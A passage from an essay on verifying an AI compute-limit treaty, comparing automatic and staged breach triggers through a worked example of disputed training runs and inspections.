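These kinds of evidence fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Evidence that a training run exceeded a treaty's compute limit could create a presumption of breach, which the accused state would have to answer before breach was decided. The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. Under Article 52(2), the provider of a model above the Act's threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence that the model does not pose it.

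The accused state would have to pause the run at once and preserve the weights and records. Without a pause, it could finish training during the inquiry. It would then explain the evidence, for instance by showing that part of the work was inference for customers.

If the explanation left doubts, inspectors would examine the chip-hours, the training records and the weights. Neither leading state should be able to veto the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model, because its Executive Council can stop a short-notice inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. That procedure has a political weakness, since no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An AI treaty could avoid the need for a dramatic request by making inspection automatic when a state fails to rebut the presumption.

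An inspection could greatly change the estimated chance that a rival has cheated. In the earlier example based on O'Neill's formula, that chance was 30 per cent after an alarm. Suppose inspectors find unexplained computation in 90 per cent of real violations and 5 per cent of innocent cases, and that their errors are independent of the alarm's. If they find some, the chance of cheating rises to about 88 per cent. If they find none, it falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a state should usually wait for the inspection before it restarts its own training.

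The response would then depend on the violation. If a company exceeded the limit by a few per cent because it miscounted, its government might have to delete that version of the model and accept closer monitoring. If a state secretly trained a model at twice the limit, the other states could suspend their own limits. Refusing inspectors or destroying records would have the same consequence, because otherwise a violator would be safer obstructing an inspection than cooperating with it.

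One objection is that a state that has already finished a forbidden model can copy the weights and use them while the inquiry continues. Short deadlines limit the damage, and the treaty could let the other parties assemble data and reserve chips in the meantime, as long as they did not begin training. Every stage also brings back the political judgement that a numerical limit was supposed to remove. But an automatic trigger depends on judgement too, because somebody has to estimate how many operations the rival used before comparing the total with the limit.

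### One case under both triggers

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP and counts private training data towards the total. State A declares a run of 8 × 10^25. State B learns from power records that 50,000 H100s at the site were busy for 80 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which leaves 6 × 10^25 unexplained. State A replies that the remaining work was inference for customers.

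Under an automatic trigger, B may immediately begin a large run of its own because its estimate is above the limit. Under the staged trigger, A pauses any further training of the model, and inspectors compare the site's records with the company's customer accounts. Three different histories could explain the same power records.

| What happened at the site | Counted total | Automatic trigger | Staged trigger |
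|---|---|---|---|
| All the remaining work served customers | 8 × 10^25 | B resumes training against a state that complied | Inspectors clear A |
| The company saved some customers' answers and trained the model on them | 1.05 × 10^26 | B resumes training over an excess of 5 per cent | A deletes the new version and accepts closer monitoring |
| The company secretly continued training | 1.4 × 10^26 | B resumes training at once, with good reason | B may resume training after the inspection |

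The automatic trigger is better only in the last case, where it saves B perhaps a few weeks. In the other two, it starts a new race over an innocent act or an accounting error. The parties could reduce that danger by allowing an automatic response only above 2 × 10^26, but then B could do nothing in any of the three cases.

In a fourth case, the company could train within its declared 8 × 10^25 FLOP using a secret method ten times as efficient as B's. The model would be as capable as one B would need 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but the power records and customer accounts would match A's declaration, and neither version of the compute trigger would operate. B would have grounds to complain only if the treaty also let a capability test or an evaluator's report start the procedure.
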